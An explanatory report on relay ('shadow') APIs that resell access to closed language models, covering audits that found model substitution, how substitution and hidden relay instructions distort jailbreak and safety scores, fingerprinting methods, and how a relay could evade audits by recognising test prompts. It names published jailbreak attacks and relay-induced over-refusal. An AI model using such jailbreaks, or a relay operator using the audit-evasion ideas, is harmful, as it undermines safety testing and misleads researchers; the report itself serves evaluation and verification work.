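GPT-5-mini's results differed much less between the relay and official versions, which were either both right or both wrong on 92% to 95% of the medical questions. A researcher who tested a relay with GPT-5-mini would therefore have had little warning of the problem with Gemini.

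A cheaper model can also pass for the real one on a widely used benchmark. The model that relay H sold as GPT-4o-mini most closely matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When the team ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini. On AIME, a high school math competition, it scored 3.3%, against 14.4% for the real model. A researcher who checked the relay only with GPQA would probably have found nothing wrong.

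### Safety scores

The team used GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-Chat for the safety tests. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 50 from AdvBench, and combined them with four published jailbreaks: GCG, Base64, Combination and FlipAttack. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

| Model and attack | Requests | Official endpoint | Shadow APIs |
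|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash, FlipAttack | JailbreakBench | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 on all three |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, FlipAttack | AdvBench | 0.95 | About 0.82 on all three |
| GPT-5-mini, Base64 | JailbreakBench | 0.02 | 0.04 on A |
| GPT-5-mini, Base64 | AdvBench | 0.01 | 0.05 on A |

Some scores rose and others fell, but the evidence for the increases in the table is weaker. A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 across 100 requests amounts to about two more fully harmful answers, and the rise on AdvBench amounts to two more out of 50. Chance could plausibly produce differences this small.

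The drops for Gemini are much larger and appear on all three services and both sets of requests. In a separate statistical test, the services' Gemini answers also differed from the official ones on both sets. A safety researcher using any of these services would probably have concluded that Gemini-2.5-flash resisted FlipAttack better than it did.

Gemini's lower harmfulness scores may have the same cause as its poor results in medicine and law. The grader considered whether an answer was valid as well as harmful, so a model that answers badly can score lower. If the relays made Gemini less competent, they could have made it look safer without improving its safeguards. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

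When tested on JailbreakBench, relays A and H returned DeepSeek-Chat answers that were more harmful than the official endpoint's under the Combination attack but less harmful under FlipAttack. A researcher therefore could not correct for the relay by adding a fixed amount to every score.

### Which model answered

The team also tried to identify the model behind each endpoint with LLMmap, a tool that compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints gave answers that most closely matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but much less closely than the official endpoint did.

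| Claimed developer | Endpoints | Failed | Closest match for the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 5 | GLM-4-9B (twice), Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o, GPT-5 |
| Google | 9 | 2 | Gemini-2.5-flash (twice) |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 4 | DeepSeek-Chat (twice), DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemma-2-9B |

The failure rate for Western closed models was 7 of 18, or 39%, compared with 46% overall. The other four failures involved DeepSeek models, which researchers in China can access without a relay.

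Four of the seven OpenAI and Google failures matched a larger or newer model from the same company than the one the customer had ordered. GPT-5, for example, appeared in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to save money would not normally supply a more expensive model, so some of these cases may be routing mistakes or errors by LLMmap. If the match is right, though, a paper that used the service to test GPT-5-mini reports results for GPT-5 under the wrong name.

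Two of the other three matches are doubtful. The endpoints that A and E sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small model from Zhipu AI. But they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, and a model that small should have scored much lower. LLMmap can match an endpoint only to a model on its list, so these endpoints may have used a stronger model that was not on the list.

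False alarms probably account for few, if any, of the 11 failures. Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints whose real models they knew. It wrongly flagged genuine models in 3% of trials and missed substitutes in 5%. At a 3% error rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would be expected to fail by mistake.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result: LLMmap wrongly flagged five of 16 genuine endpoints. At that rate, seven or eight of the 24 would fail even if every seller were honest. The 3% figure is probably closer for this audit, since the CISPA team had added the audited models to LLMmap's list and LLMmap correctly identified all eight official endpoints. But their check covered only three genuine endpoints, so the true number of substitutions could still be well below 11.

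### When the right model gives the wrong answers

Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identification check on all three services, but its accuracy on the medical questions fell by about 47 points. So researchers cannot assume that a relay's results are sound just because it supplies the right model.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have used the real Gemini but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. A relay could also shorten the prompt or add its own instructions. On one question about transferring a patient in labour, all three services chose the same wrong option in all three runs, while the official endpoint was right every time. The three services also agreed with the official endpoint on nearly the same share of medical questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. They may have shared a supplier, but the team could not establish the cause.

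Instructions added by a relay are a particular problem for safety research because they can change what a model refuses. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent identical requests to relays and official APIs and compared the input token counts each reported. Five of the 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more tokens than the official API. These relays may have added hidden text to the prompts or misreported the count.

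In an early trial in the same study, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusals. They did not isolate the cause, but a hidden instruction from a relay could plausibly have an effect of this size.

### How a substitute distorts a measured rate

Suppose a relay sends a share *s* of a study's calls to a substitute and the rest to the real model. An attack succeeds against the real model at rate *a* and against the substitute at rate *b*. On average, the study will measure a success rate of

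(1 − *s*)*a* + *sb*

If the attack succeeds 10% of the time against the real model and 60% against the substitute, and the substitute receives 30% of the calls, the result is

(0.7 × 10%) + (0.3 × 60%) = 7% + 18% = 25%

The study makes the real model look two and a half times as vulnerable as it is. The error is *s*(*b* − *a*), or 15 percentage points here. If the substitute resisted the attack better than the real model, the real model would look safer than it is.

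A larger study does not solve the problem. With 2,000 calls, the standard error of the 25% figure is only about 1 percentage point, so the researcher would be confident in a number that is far from the true value.

Knowing how many calls reached a substitute model would not be enough to correct the result either. If 30% did and the substitute's success rate is unknown, the measured success rate of 25% is consistent with the requested model's true rate being anywhere from 0% to about 36%.

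Model substitution can also distort comparisons between prompts. In the invented example from the first section, a model complied with 5% of plain requests and 8% of those that looked like school exercises. Suppose a substitute model receives 30% of the calls and complies with 60% of both kinds. The measured rates become 21.5% and 23.6%, so the difference shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.1. With 2,000 requests of each kind, the standard error of the difference also rises, from about 0.8 points to 1.3. The researcher could easily dismiss a real effect as chance.

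A relay can also create a false effect if it changes the share of calls it sends to a substitute model during a study. Suppose the two wordings work equally well, each succeeding 5% of the time against the real model and 60% against the substitute. If the substitute receives 10% of the calls during the first run and 30% during the second, the measured rates are 10.5% and 21.5%, and the second wording appears about twice as effective. Sending requests with the two wordings in random order largely removes the false difference, but both rates remain too high.

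The formula assumes that the substitute's share is the same for every prompt. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a more general version in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, where the share can vary with the prompt and the settings. They warn that a relay might recognise likely test questions and send those to the real model. A researcher could then check the relay, find nothing wrong and still have a substitute answer many of her red-teaming prompts.

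The formula also leaves out faults like the one that seems to have affected Gemini. If the real model answers every call but the relay has changed its settings, *s* is zero and the results can still be badly wrong.

Some studies also use a relay to access the model that grades the answers, so the relay could substitute a weaker model there too. A weaker grader might miss harmful answers or mark harmless ones as harmful, even if the tested model is genuine.

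### Later audits

The CISPA tests covered three services, and the models tested were already old by late 2026. Three later audits examined other services, and two of those audits included Claude.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which sell several companies' models through one connection. It reported silent model substitution, inaccurate billing and poorer memory of earlier messages in long conversations. If a gateway drops early messages, an attack that a red-teamer builds up over many messages may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's safeguards.

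The table lists the main results of the other audits. Their rates are not directly comparable because the teams used different tests and chose their services differently.

| Audit | Services tested | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | Eight GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models | 11 of 24 endpoints failed identification |
| Fang and colleagues | 6 | Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 28 endpoints differed from the official model |
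| Wu and colleagues | 20 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 9 relays differed on at least one model in the first round |

Six of the seven endpoints that Fang and colleagues flagged claimed to serve Claude, while GPT-5.4 passed on all six services. On one service, Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the reference answers 48% of the time, against about 4% for the official model. Claude may therefore be riskier to test through a relay than GPT, but 28 endpoints are too few to establish a general pattern.

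Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later. Six relays differed from the official models both times, but seven of the 35 relay-model combinations they retested changed from passing to failing or the reverse. One relay that charged the official price passed for GPT-6 Astra in the first round and scored 25 points below the official model in the second. When asked the same question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it returned some correct answers and some answers saying the prize had not yet been awarded. This would make sense if the relay was sending some calls to an older model.

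Another relay refused 29 of 135 harmless requests to Claude Opus 5, while the official API refused one. A researcher studying whether Claude is too cautious could have published the relay's refusal rate as Claude's.

Relays can also distort tests of agents. Four relays returned requests to use a software tool even though the researchers had told the model not to use any. The official APIs never did this. A researcher testing whether an agent obeys limits on its tools could mistake the relay's behaviour for the model's.

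The evidence on price is mixed. The CISPA team found that price did not predict the loss of accuracy. But when Fang and colleagues compared cheap and expensive options for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same seven services, the cheap option failed on five and the expensive option on one. In the November audit, 7 of the 10 low-priced relays differed from the official models, compared with 2 of the 10 others, though a gap that large could be chance (*p* = 0.07). Cheap access is probably riskier, but paying full price does not guarantee the real model.

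The November audit covers the newest models, but it may not cover the relays that researchers in China use. The team sent all its requests from the United States and chose only relays with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal. The CISPA audit tested older models, but all three of its services accepted Alipay, so they may be closer to the Chinese market.

The teams could show that the relays' answers differed from the official ones, but because they couldn't see inside the relays, they couldn't tell whether the seller, one of its suppliers or a technical fault was responsible.

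### Disclosure and responsibility

Zhang and colleagues do not treat the use of a shadow API as evidence of misconduct. When researchers wrote most of the 187 papers, the risks were not widely known and no rule required them to verify an endpoint. This defence is weaker for papers written since the audit, whose authors could have known about the problem. The team withheld the 187 papers' titles and authors' names, and has been contacting the authors privately to suggest that they check their results or repeat the experiments on official endpoints. Some have acknowledged the messages.

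The team recommends official access wherever it is available. Researchers who use another service should check it before the study, keep checking it during the study, and publish:

- the endpoint's full address, the claimed model version, the date of access and the price tier;
- the results of the identity checks and the accuracy of at least three separate runs;
- the raw answers, with details such as response times and token counts, so that others can examine them later.

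If the endpoint fails any check, researchers should not present the results as those of the claimed model.

Few relays would meet this standard. The checks include the seller's legal identity and its Chinese internet registration, which only H had among the 17 services. H still failed identification for four of its eight models. The checks also require comparison answers from the official endpoint, which a researcher in China usually cannot get without help from abroad.

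Researchers also have reasons not to name the relay they used in a paper. Naming it amounts to admitting that the study used access the provider forbids, and the provider could use the relay's address to find and close its accounts. If conferences rejected every paper that named a relay, authors would probably stop naming them. The CISPA team's decision not to blame individual authors may therefore produce more honest reporting than a penalty would.

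Repeating an affected study can be inexpensive. The team estimated that if experiments in 30% of the 187 papers had to be repeated, each paper would require $50 to $500 for API calls and $2,000 for a researcher's time, or at most $140,000 in total. A group in Shanghai would have more trouble finding someone with official access to run the calls.

The team wants model providers to offer sponsored access for academics and a cheap way to verify an endpoint. It also asks conferences to tell reviewers to treat an undisclosed or unverified endpoint as they would a dataset of unknown origin. No conference appears to have responded publicly. Several sellers have put "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, but a seller's own badge is weak evidence of which model a researcher will get.

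## How to test which model an endpoint serves

If a relay claims to sell access to Claude, a researcher can ask the model "What model are you?", but the answer doesn't prove much, whether or not it is "Claude".

A relay can make a cheap model identify itself as Claude by adding an instruction such as "You are Claude" before the prompt. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA. Asking the models who they were then identified them much less accurately.

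Genuine models also misidentify themselves, often because developers trained them on other models' answers. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4 and that one of Alibaba's Qwen2 models named DeepMind. Models that correctly identify their developer can usually name only their family, which doesn't help a researcher tell GPT-5 from GPT-5-mini.

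Better tests compare the endpoint's answers with those of the real model. The CISPA team used two such tests, LLMmap and Model Equality Testing.

### LLMmap

Different models refuse requests in different words and react differently to odd questions. LLMmap uses these habits as a fingerprint:

1. The tester sends eight queries, chosen from a pool of about 50 for how well they work together. The pool includes questions about the model itself, harmful requests, ethical questions and sentences that mix languages.
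2. A text-embedding model turns each query and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content.
3. A small neural network combines the eight pairs into a single list of 384 numbers, the signature.
4. The tester measures the distance from this signature to those of known models in a library and picks the closest.

Pasquini and colleagues trained LLMmap's network to produce similar signatures for the same model even when its instructions or temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) changed. LLMmap can therefore often recognise a model inside a third-party app.

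LLMmap identified the right model 95.3% of the time among the 42 models it was trained on, and about 90% of the time with only three queries. Accuracy fell to 81.2% for models added to its library after training. The lower figure is more relevant to frontier research, because developers release new models faster than anyone is likely to retrain LLMmap.

LLMmap may also struggle with modified models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to match derived models to their parent models, and it ranked the correct parent first in only 5 of 22 cases. This task is harder than the one LLMmap was built for.

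A large distance can also be a warning even when the closest match is the claimed model. Zhang and colleagues recommend flagging an endpoint whose distance is more than 1.25 times the official endpoint's. The official GPT-5-mini was 14.57 from its library entry, and relay A's version was 18.63, or 1.28 times as far. But the official distance had a standard deviation of 3.82, so a gap of about 4 could easily be chance.

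### Model Equality Testing

A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, some more often than others. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects answers to the same prompts from two endpoints and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, which doesn't require a list of possible substitute models.

The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple one, the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If *x* and *x′* are official answers and *y* and *y′* are the relay's, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

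MMD = average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

where *k* is the kernel. If both endpoints serve the same model in the same way, an official answer should resemble a relay answer about as much as it resembles another official one, and the MMD should be close to zero.

Suppose a researcher asks each endpoint three times to describe the sea in three words:

| Official endpoint | Relay |
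|---|---|
| vast blue calm | wide grey cold |
| vast blue cold | wide grey calm |
| vast deep calm | wide blue cold |

The three pairs of official answers match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3. The relay's pairs have the same average. The nine pairs that combine an official answer with a relay answer have six matches in total, an average of 2/3. So

MMD = 5/3 + 5/3 − (2 × 2/3) = 2

To judge whether an MMD of 2 is large, the researcher pools the six answers and recalculates the MMD for all 20 ways of assigning three answers to each endpoint. Only two give an MMD of 2 or more: the original grouping and the same grouping with the labels swapped. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the endpoints are the same, is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

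The result misses the usual cutoff of 0.05, even though the answers look quite different, because no result could reach it with only three answers from each endpoint. With four from each, there are 70 possible groupings, so the p-value can be as low as 2/70, or about 0.03. Real tests have too many groupings to check them all, so the tester checks a random sample, often of a thousand.

Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers each, for a total of 250 answers per endpoint, and cut each answer off at 50 tokens. With that sample, their test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a compressed or watermarked version of a model in about 77 of 100 trials. It detected every swap between different models except within the Llama family, where it detected some swaps only about three-quarters of the time. They also audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's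 Llama models, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the published weights.

### Calibration on known endpoints

The CISPA team also tried Model Equality Testing, with 600 requests, on the six known endpoints it had used to check LLMmap.

| | LLMmap | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Which known model is closest | Whether two endpoints' answers differ |
| Calls in the original paper | 8 | About 250 to each endpoint |
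| Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | 3% | 4.67% |
| Substitutes missed | 5% | 18.67% |
| Overall accuracy | 96% | 88.33% |

Suppose that, of 1,000 relays, 500 are honest and 500 replace the model on every call. At these error rates, Model Equality Testing would pass about 477 of the honest relays and 93 of the dishonest ones, so about 16% of those that passed would be selling a substitute. For LLMmap, the figure would be about 5%. Both estimates assume that the substitutes real relays use are no harder to detect than the team's three, one of which was a 9-billion-parameter model presented as GPT-5.

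### Why the two methods can disagree

LLMmap is designed to identify a model despite changes in its settings, which Model Equality Testing can detect. If a relay uses the real model but changes its temperature or adds hidden instructions, LLMmap may still name the model correctly, and Model Equality Testing may correctly show that the answers differ.

This may explain the results for Gemini-2.5-flash in the CISPA audit. LLMmap matched the model on all three relays, but Model Equality Testing found that all three relays' answers to harmful requests differed from the official ones. The same test found no difference for any relay on the AIME mathematics problems. A pass therefore applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so a red-teamer can't rely on a pass from mathematics questions.

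LLMmap can also detect a mismatch where Model Equality Testing finds none. LLMmap matched relay E's Gemini-2.0-flash to Gemini-2.5-flash, while Model Equality Testing found a difference on the GPQA science questions but not on AIME. Two versions from one model family can answer some prompts so similarly that 250 answers would not be enough to tell them apart.

Passing both tests does not prove that an endpoint serves the model it claims to. Relay A's Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 percentage points below the official endpoint on AIME, yet it was exactly as far from its library entry as the official model was, and Model Equality Testing found no difference between the two on AIME. The kernel may be part of the reason, because it compares answers position by position. One extra word at the start of a long solution shifts everything after it, so even two answers from the same model may have few matches.

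Failing a test does not prove fraud either. Honest providers also change a model's answers through undocumented settings, such as default instructions and repetition penalties (*API-TAIL*, 2026). Cai and colleagues note that even copies of the same model from reputable hosts can have a large MMD.

### How a few diverted calls escape a small audit

A relay can save money by sending only some calls to a cheaper model. If it diverts a share *s* of calls at random and the tester recognises every diverted answer, the chance of catching it with *n* test calls is

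1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

| Share of calls diverted | Chance with 20 test calls | Chance with 60 test calls | Calls needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 14 |

In the 12,000-call study from the first section, diverting 5% would put about 600 answers from the wrong model into the results.

No current method recognises every diverted answer. If the tester recognises only half of them, the chance of detecting a 5% diversion with 60 calls falls from 95% to 78%. LLMmap identifies a model from eight answers taken together. At a 5% diversion rate, there is a 66% chance that all eight come from the real model, and one odd answer may not change the match. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 24 queries. At the same diversion rate, all 24 would still reach the real model 29% of the time.

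Model Equality Testing is also much less effective when a relay mixes answers from the real model with answers from a substitute. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from compressed versions of the same models. When 20% came from the compressed version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would have flagged answers from the original model alone. A completely different model would be easier to detect, but a relay can use a compressed version instead.

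Newer methods target partial substitution. *API-TAIL* first adjusts for settings that affect all answers, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely to have come from the claimed model. According to its abstract, it can detect low rates of substitution with few queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of diverted calls and tries to identify the substitute.

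### When the seller recognises the test

The calculation assumes that the relay treats test calls like any others. If it recognises them and sends them all to the real model, *s* is zero for the test calls, however high it is for the rest of the study. The test would then detect no substitution, whether it used 60 calls or 6,000.

A standard test can be easy to recognise. Cai and colleagues describe sellers checking incoming prompts against lists of known benchmark questions, or looking for similar prompts. LLMmap's eight queries are public. Pasquini and colleagues studied a related case, in which an operator wants to hide which model an app uses. When the operator detected two types of query from the model's answers and replaced those answers, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. A relay operator who wants to pass the test only needs to detect the queries and forward them to the real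 model.

Testers can use less conspicuous prompts. Pasquini and colleagues found that LLMmap can identify models from ordinary requests, such as rewriting a sentence, though it needs more queries. Model Equality Testing works with any prompts, so a red-teamer could use a random selection from her own study. To pass the test, the relay would then have to send her study's prompts to the real model too.

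Testers also need to spread their calls over time. If a relay uses a substitute only when demand is high, 60 calls sent in one quiet minute could all reach the real model. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating a short set of queries daily or every few thousand requests. A seller may learn to recognise a fixed set, so the prompts should vary too.

### The missing reference answers

Both methods require answers from the real model. LLMmap uses them to create the model's library entry, and Model Equality Testing compares them with answers from the endpoint being tested. For a closed model, they have to come from the official endpoint or an authorised host, and researchers barred by the provider cannot collect them there.

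Collecting the reference answers from a second relay does not solve this, because it only shows whether the two relays agree. Both may buy from the same supplier, as the three relays in the CISPA audit may have done for Gemini-2.5-flash.

A researcher in Shanghai can still check whether a relay has changed. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference sample can come from the same endpoint at an earlier date, so she could collect 250 answers before her study and 250 afterwards. A difference between the two sets would suggest that the model or its settings had changed, but the test would not detect a substitute that the relay had served from the start.

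Log-probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each token, can reveal smaller changes than the text alone. Cai and colleagues consider them the best evidence available from software, but checking them requires a copy of the model's weights, which rules out closed models. Many providers also return few log-probabilities or none. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the top 20 candidate tokens and Anthropic returned none.

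### Published reference samples and partners

Someone with official access could publish reference answers for others to compare against. Gao and colleagues released about 1.1 million answers to 440 prompts, but only from open-weight Mistral and Llama models. A similar collection of answers from Claude or GPT would be much more useful to researchers in China.

The collection would have to record the model version, date and all settings, and be replaced whenever the provider updated the model. Small mismatches matter. Gao and colleagues found that one standard template for Llama-3.1 inserted the current date into the prompt, while the commercial endpoints apparently did not. A relay's operator could also download the collection and program the relay to recognise its prompts. Regularly publishing new prompts and keeping some private would help.

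A reference set for one audit can be small, which may ease any concern among providers that published answers could help distillers. For example, 250 answers of 50 tokens each total 12,500 tokens, while the Shanghai Jiao Tong team selected about 5,000 answers for its distillation work. LLMmap users could also share only the 384-number signatures, which contain no text to train on.

A partner with official access could write prompts the seller has never seen and collect the reference answers within about an hour. This is probably the most practical check today, and it takes far fewer official calls than the study itself. But the partner must not send the prompts through the relay beforehand, and must use the same settings as the researcher.

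### Signed responses

A provider could also digitally sign each answer with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. If the signature covered the prompt, settings, model version and answer, a relay could not change any of them without invalidating the signature.

If the provider signed each answer, the researcher could check every call without reference answers, and a relay could no longer divert 5% of calls unnoticed. The signature would have to cover everything the provider received. Otherwise a relay could add hidden instructions and still pass on a validly signed answer. A relay could also remove the signatures, but customers would notice.

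*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SUMMARK, which hides a watermark in the short summary of its reasoning that a model may show beside its answer. An independent auditor chooses a secret set of words for each model, and the provider uses a small add-on that makes the summaries contain those words more often. The auditor later counts these words and compares the total with the number expected for that model.

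SUMMARK's auditor needs only the summary and the model's claimed name, so a researcher in Beijing could have her results checked without official access. But SUMMARK verifies only the summary, so a relay could get a genuine one from the real model and show it beside a cheaper model's answer. Checking the watermark also gives a statistical result, which is less certain than verifying a digital signature, and heavy rewriting weakens the watermark.

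### Secure hardware and proofs

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. The hardware produces a signed report identifying the software and model weights loaded there. A user compares this report with the identifier the model's developer has published. The weights can remain secret.

Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without this protection. With 64 requests at once, which resembles commercial use, the protected version produced 2.88% fewer tokens per second. With a single request, it produced 15.38% fewer. Speed is therefore probably not the main obstacle, though a frontier model spread over many chips might perform differently.

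Secure hardware requires the user to trust the chip maker instead of the company running the model. The user also needs a secure link between the hardware's attestation report and each answer, or a relay could show a genuine report and then answer with a different model. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust defence against substitution, but think the main barrier is getting providers to adopt it.

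With a cryptographic proof, a provider could show that it had run the promised model without revealing the weights or relying on special hardware. Earlier versions were far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite one that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a proof-based audit designed to add little overhead for honest providers, but providers would still have to take part.

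Signatures, watermarks, secure hardware and proofs all require cooperation from the company that bars the researcher. The company has some reason to offer them, because customers of authorised hosts also want to know which model they are paying for. But a way to verify answers from a relay would also make the relay more attractive to buyers, so Anthropic or OpenAI might limit verification to approved customers. For open-weight models, any host could offer secure hardware without asking the developer.

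## How Chinese groups test Western models

Chinese groups have continued to test Western closed models since OpenAI's block in 2024 and Anthropic's ownership rule in 2025. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, published its first broad assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covered seven areas of risk, from hacking to self-replication. In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessments of five of these areas in version 1.5 of the report.

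Also in February, a team led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026), a survey of 22 models. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated test of AI agents from June, shares part of the benchmark's name and probably comes from the same group.

| Study | Design | Main result | Recent Western closed model, and delay | Access route |
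|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Seven risk areas, graded green, yellow or red | No model reached red | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | 13 models; the hacking test has 32 challenges | Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on hacking | GPT-5.2: testing ended within 51 days of release | Not stated in the section on models |
| Tong and colleagues, February 2026 | 22 models, 94 types of risk, with and without jailbreaks | Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the fewest unsafe answers on catastrophic risks | GPT-5.2: published about two months after release | Not stated in the experimental setup |
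| *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, June 2026 | 12 models acting as agents over several turns | Gemini-2.5-Flash behaved unsafely in over 70% of tests | Gemini-3-Flash: published about six months after release | Unconfirmed |

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, runs a platform for ongoing monitoring of models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The platform covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and its first report dealt with the third quarter of 2025. Concordia criticises one-off evaluations because they don't track changes over time. Tracking those changes requires access to every new model, so a closed account would disrupt the project more than it would disrupt a single study.

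### Hacking tests in Shanghai

The hacking tests by Liu and colleagues show roughly how much access such work needs. They used PACEbench, a set of 32 challenges in which an AI agent has to break into computers in a sealed test environment and find a hidden string. Seventeen challenges involve a single vulnerable machine. Seven spread the targets over several machines, often among harmless ones, and five require the agent to use one machine to reach the next. In the last three, a firewall like those on real websites protects the target.

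The agent gets up to five attempts at each challenge, with a limit of 80 steps for the single machines and 150 for everything else. If each step takes one call, testing one model can take up to

(17 × 5 × 80) + (15 × 5 × 150) = 18,050 calls

The agents often stop earlier, but the team must still have had some way of sending automated requests to Claude and GPT-5.2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.335 out of 1, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 0.280 and Alibaba's Qwen3-max at 0.190. None of the agents completed the hardest chained attack. Claude and Gemini-3-Pro got into the first machine but could not move on to the next.

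The results table and the text are inconsistent on the firewall challenges. In the table, Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 each score 0.333, or one success in three, but according to the text, no model succeeded in any of them. These challenges count for a fifth of the total score, so if the text is right, Claude's total falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21. Claude would still come first, but GPT-5.2 would be barely ahead of Qwen3-max.

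xAI's Grok-4 scored only 0.012, the lowest of the ten models in the table and surprisingly low for a frontier model. Grok may have refused the tasks or worked badly with the agent software. A faulty or substituted endpoint could also produce such a score, and readers can't rule this out without knowing how the team accessed Grok.

### Jailbreak tests in Beijing

Tong and colleagues tested ten Western closed models, two Western open-weight models and ten Chinese ones. They sent many of their harmful requests twice, first as plain prompts and then inside jailbreak templates from a public collection. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged most of the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers it judged unsafe, for a selection of models.

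| Model | Catastrophic-risk scenarios | Industry prompts, plain | Industry prompts, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.41 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.90 | 2.92 | 0.33 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 29.49 | 2.08 | 3.58 |
| Grok-4 | 30.48 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open-weight) | 56.24 | 1.25 | 26.08 |
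| Qwen2.5-72B (open-weight) | 57.22 | 0.83 | 4.50 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.21 | 6.67 | 24.75 |

On the industry prompts, which cover fields such as finance, health care and power systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers when the request was placed inside a jailbreak template than when it was made directly. The templates are well known, so Anthropic may have trained Claude to refuse almost any request that uses one. A low score in the last column is therefore better evidence that a model resists familiar jailbreaks than that it resists new ones.

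Some of the gaps between models are also small in absolute terms. In the self-replication part of the catastrophic-risk test, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers 33% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did so 20% of the time. The percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that this part had about 30 questions and that the two models differed by roughly four answers.

Chinese groups that use GPT-4o as a judge need access to a Western model even when they are testing Chinese ones. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, as its judge. If a group lost access to its judge halfway through a study, this would disrupt the scoring of DeepSeek and Qwen as much as that of Claude.

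Some tests don't need a judge because a program can check the answers. *FlagEval Findings Report* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence evaluation of reasoning models, used text and image questions of this kind. This works when a question has one correct answer, but a program cannot easily tell whether a long reply would help someone build a weapon.

### Are closed models missing or late?

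No one appears to have compared Chinese safety research before and after the restrictions. A good study would also track papers from places that kept their access. Suppose the share of Chinese safety papers testing Claude fell from 40% to 30% after September 2025, while the share elsewhere fell from 50% to 45%. The extra fall in China, 5 percentage points, would be a better estimate of the ownership rule's effect than the full 10. This comparison would still miss groups that lost access and published nothing.

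The published studies show that closed models have not disappeared from Chinese work. Both February surveys include models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Both also have results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, a few weeks after announcing the ownership rule.

Some models are missing from the published results, but access restrictions don't obviously explain why. Tong and colleagues' table of industry results covers 18 of the 22 models, and the four missing ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok-4 and Grok-4-Fast) are all Western and closed. If the restrictions were the cause, Claude models would be the most likely to be missing, since Anthropic's rules are stricter than OpenAI's, but the table includes all three. The Shanghai hacking results omit three models from the team's full list, all of them open-weight.

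Neither February survey tested Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model that Anthropic released in November 2025. An account that can use Sonnet can normally use Opus too, so cost or lack of time may explain the omission better than the regional rule does.

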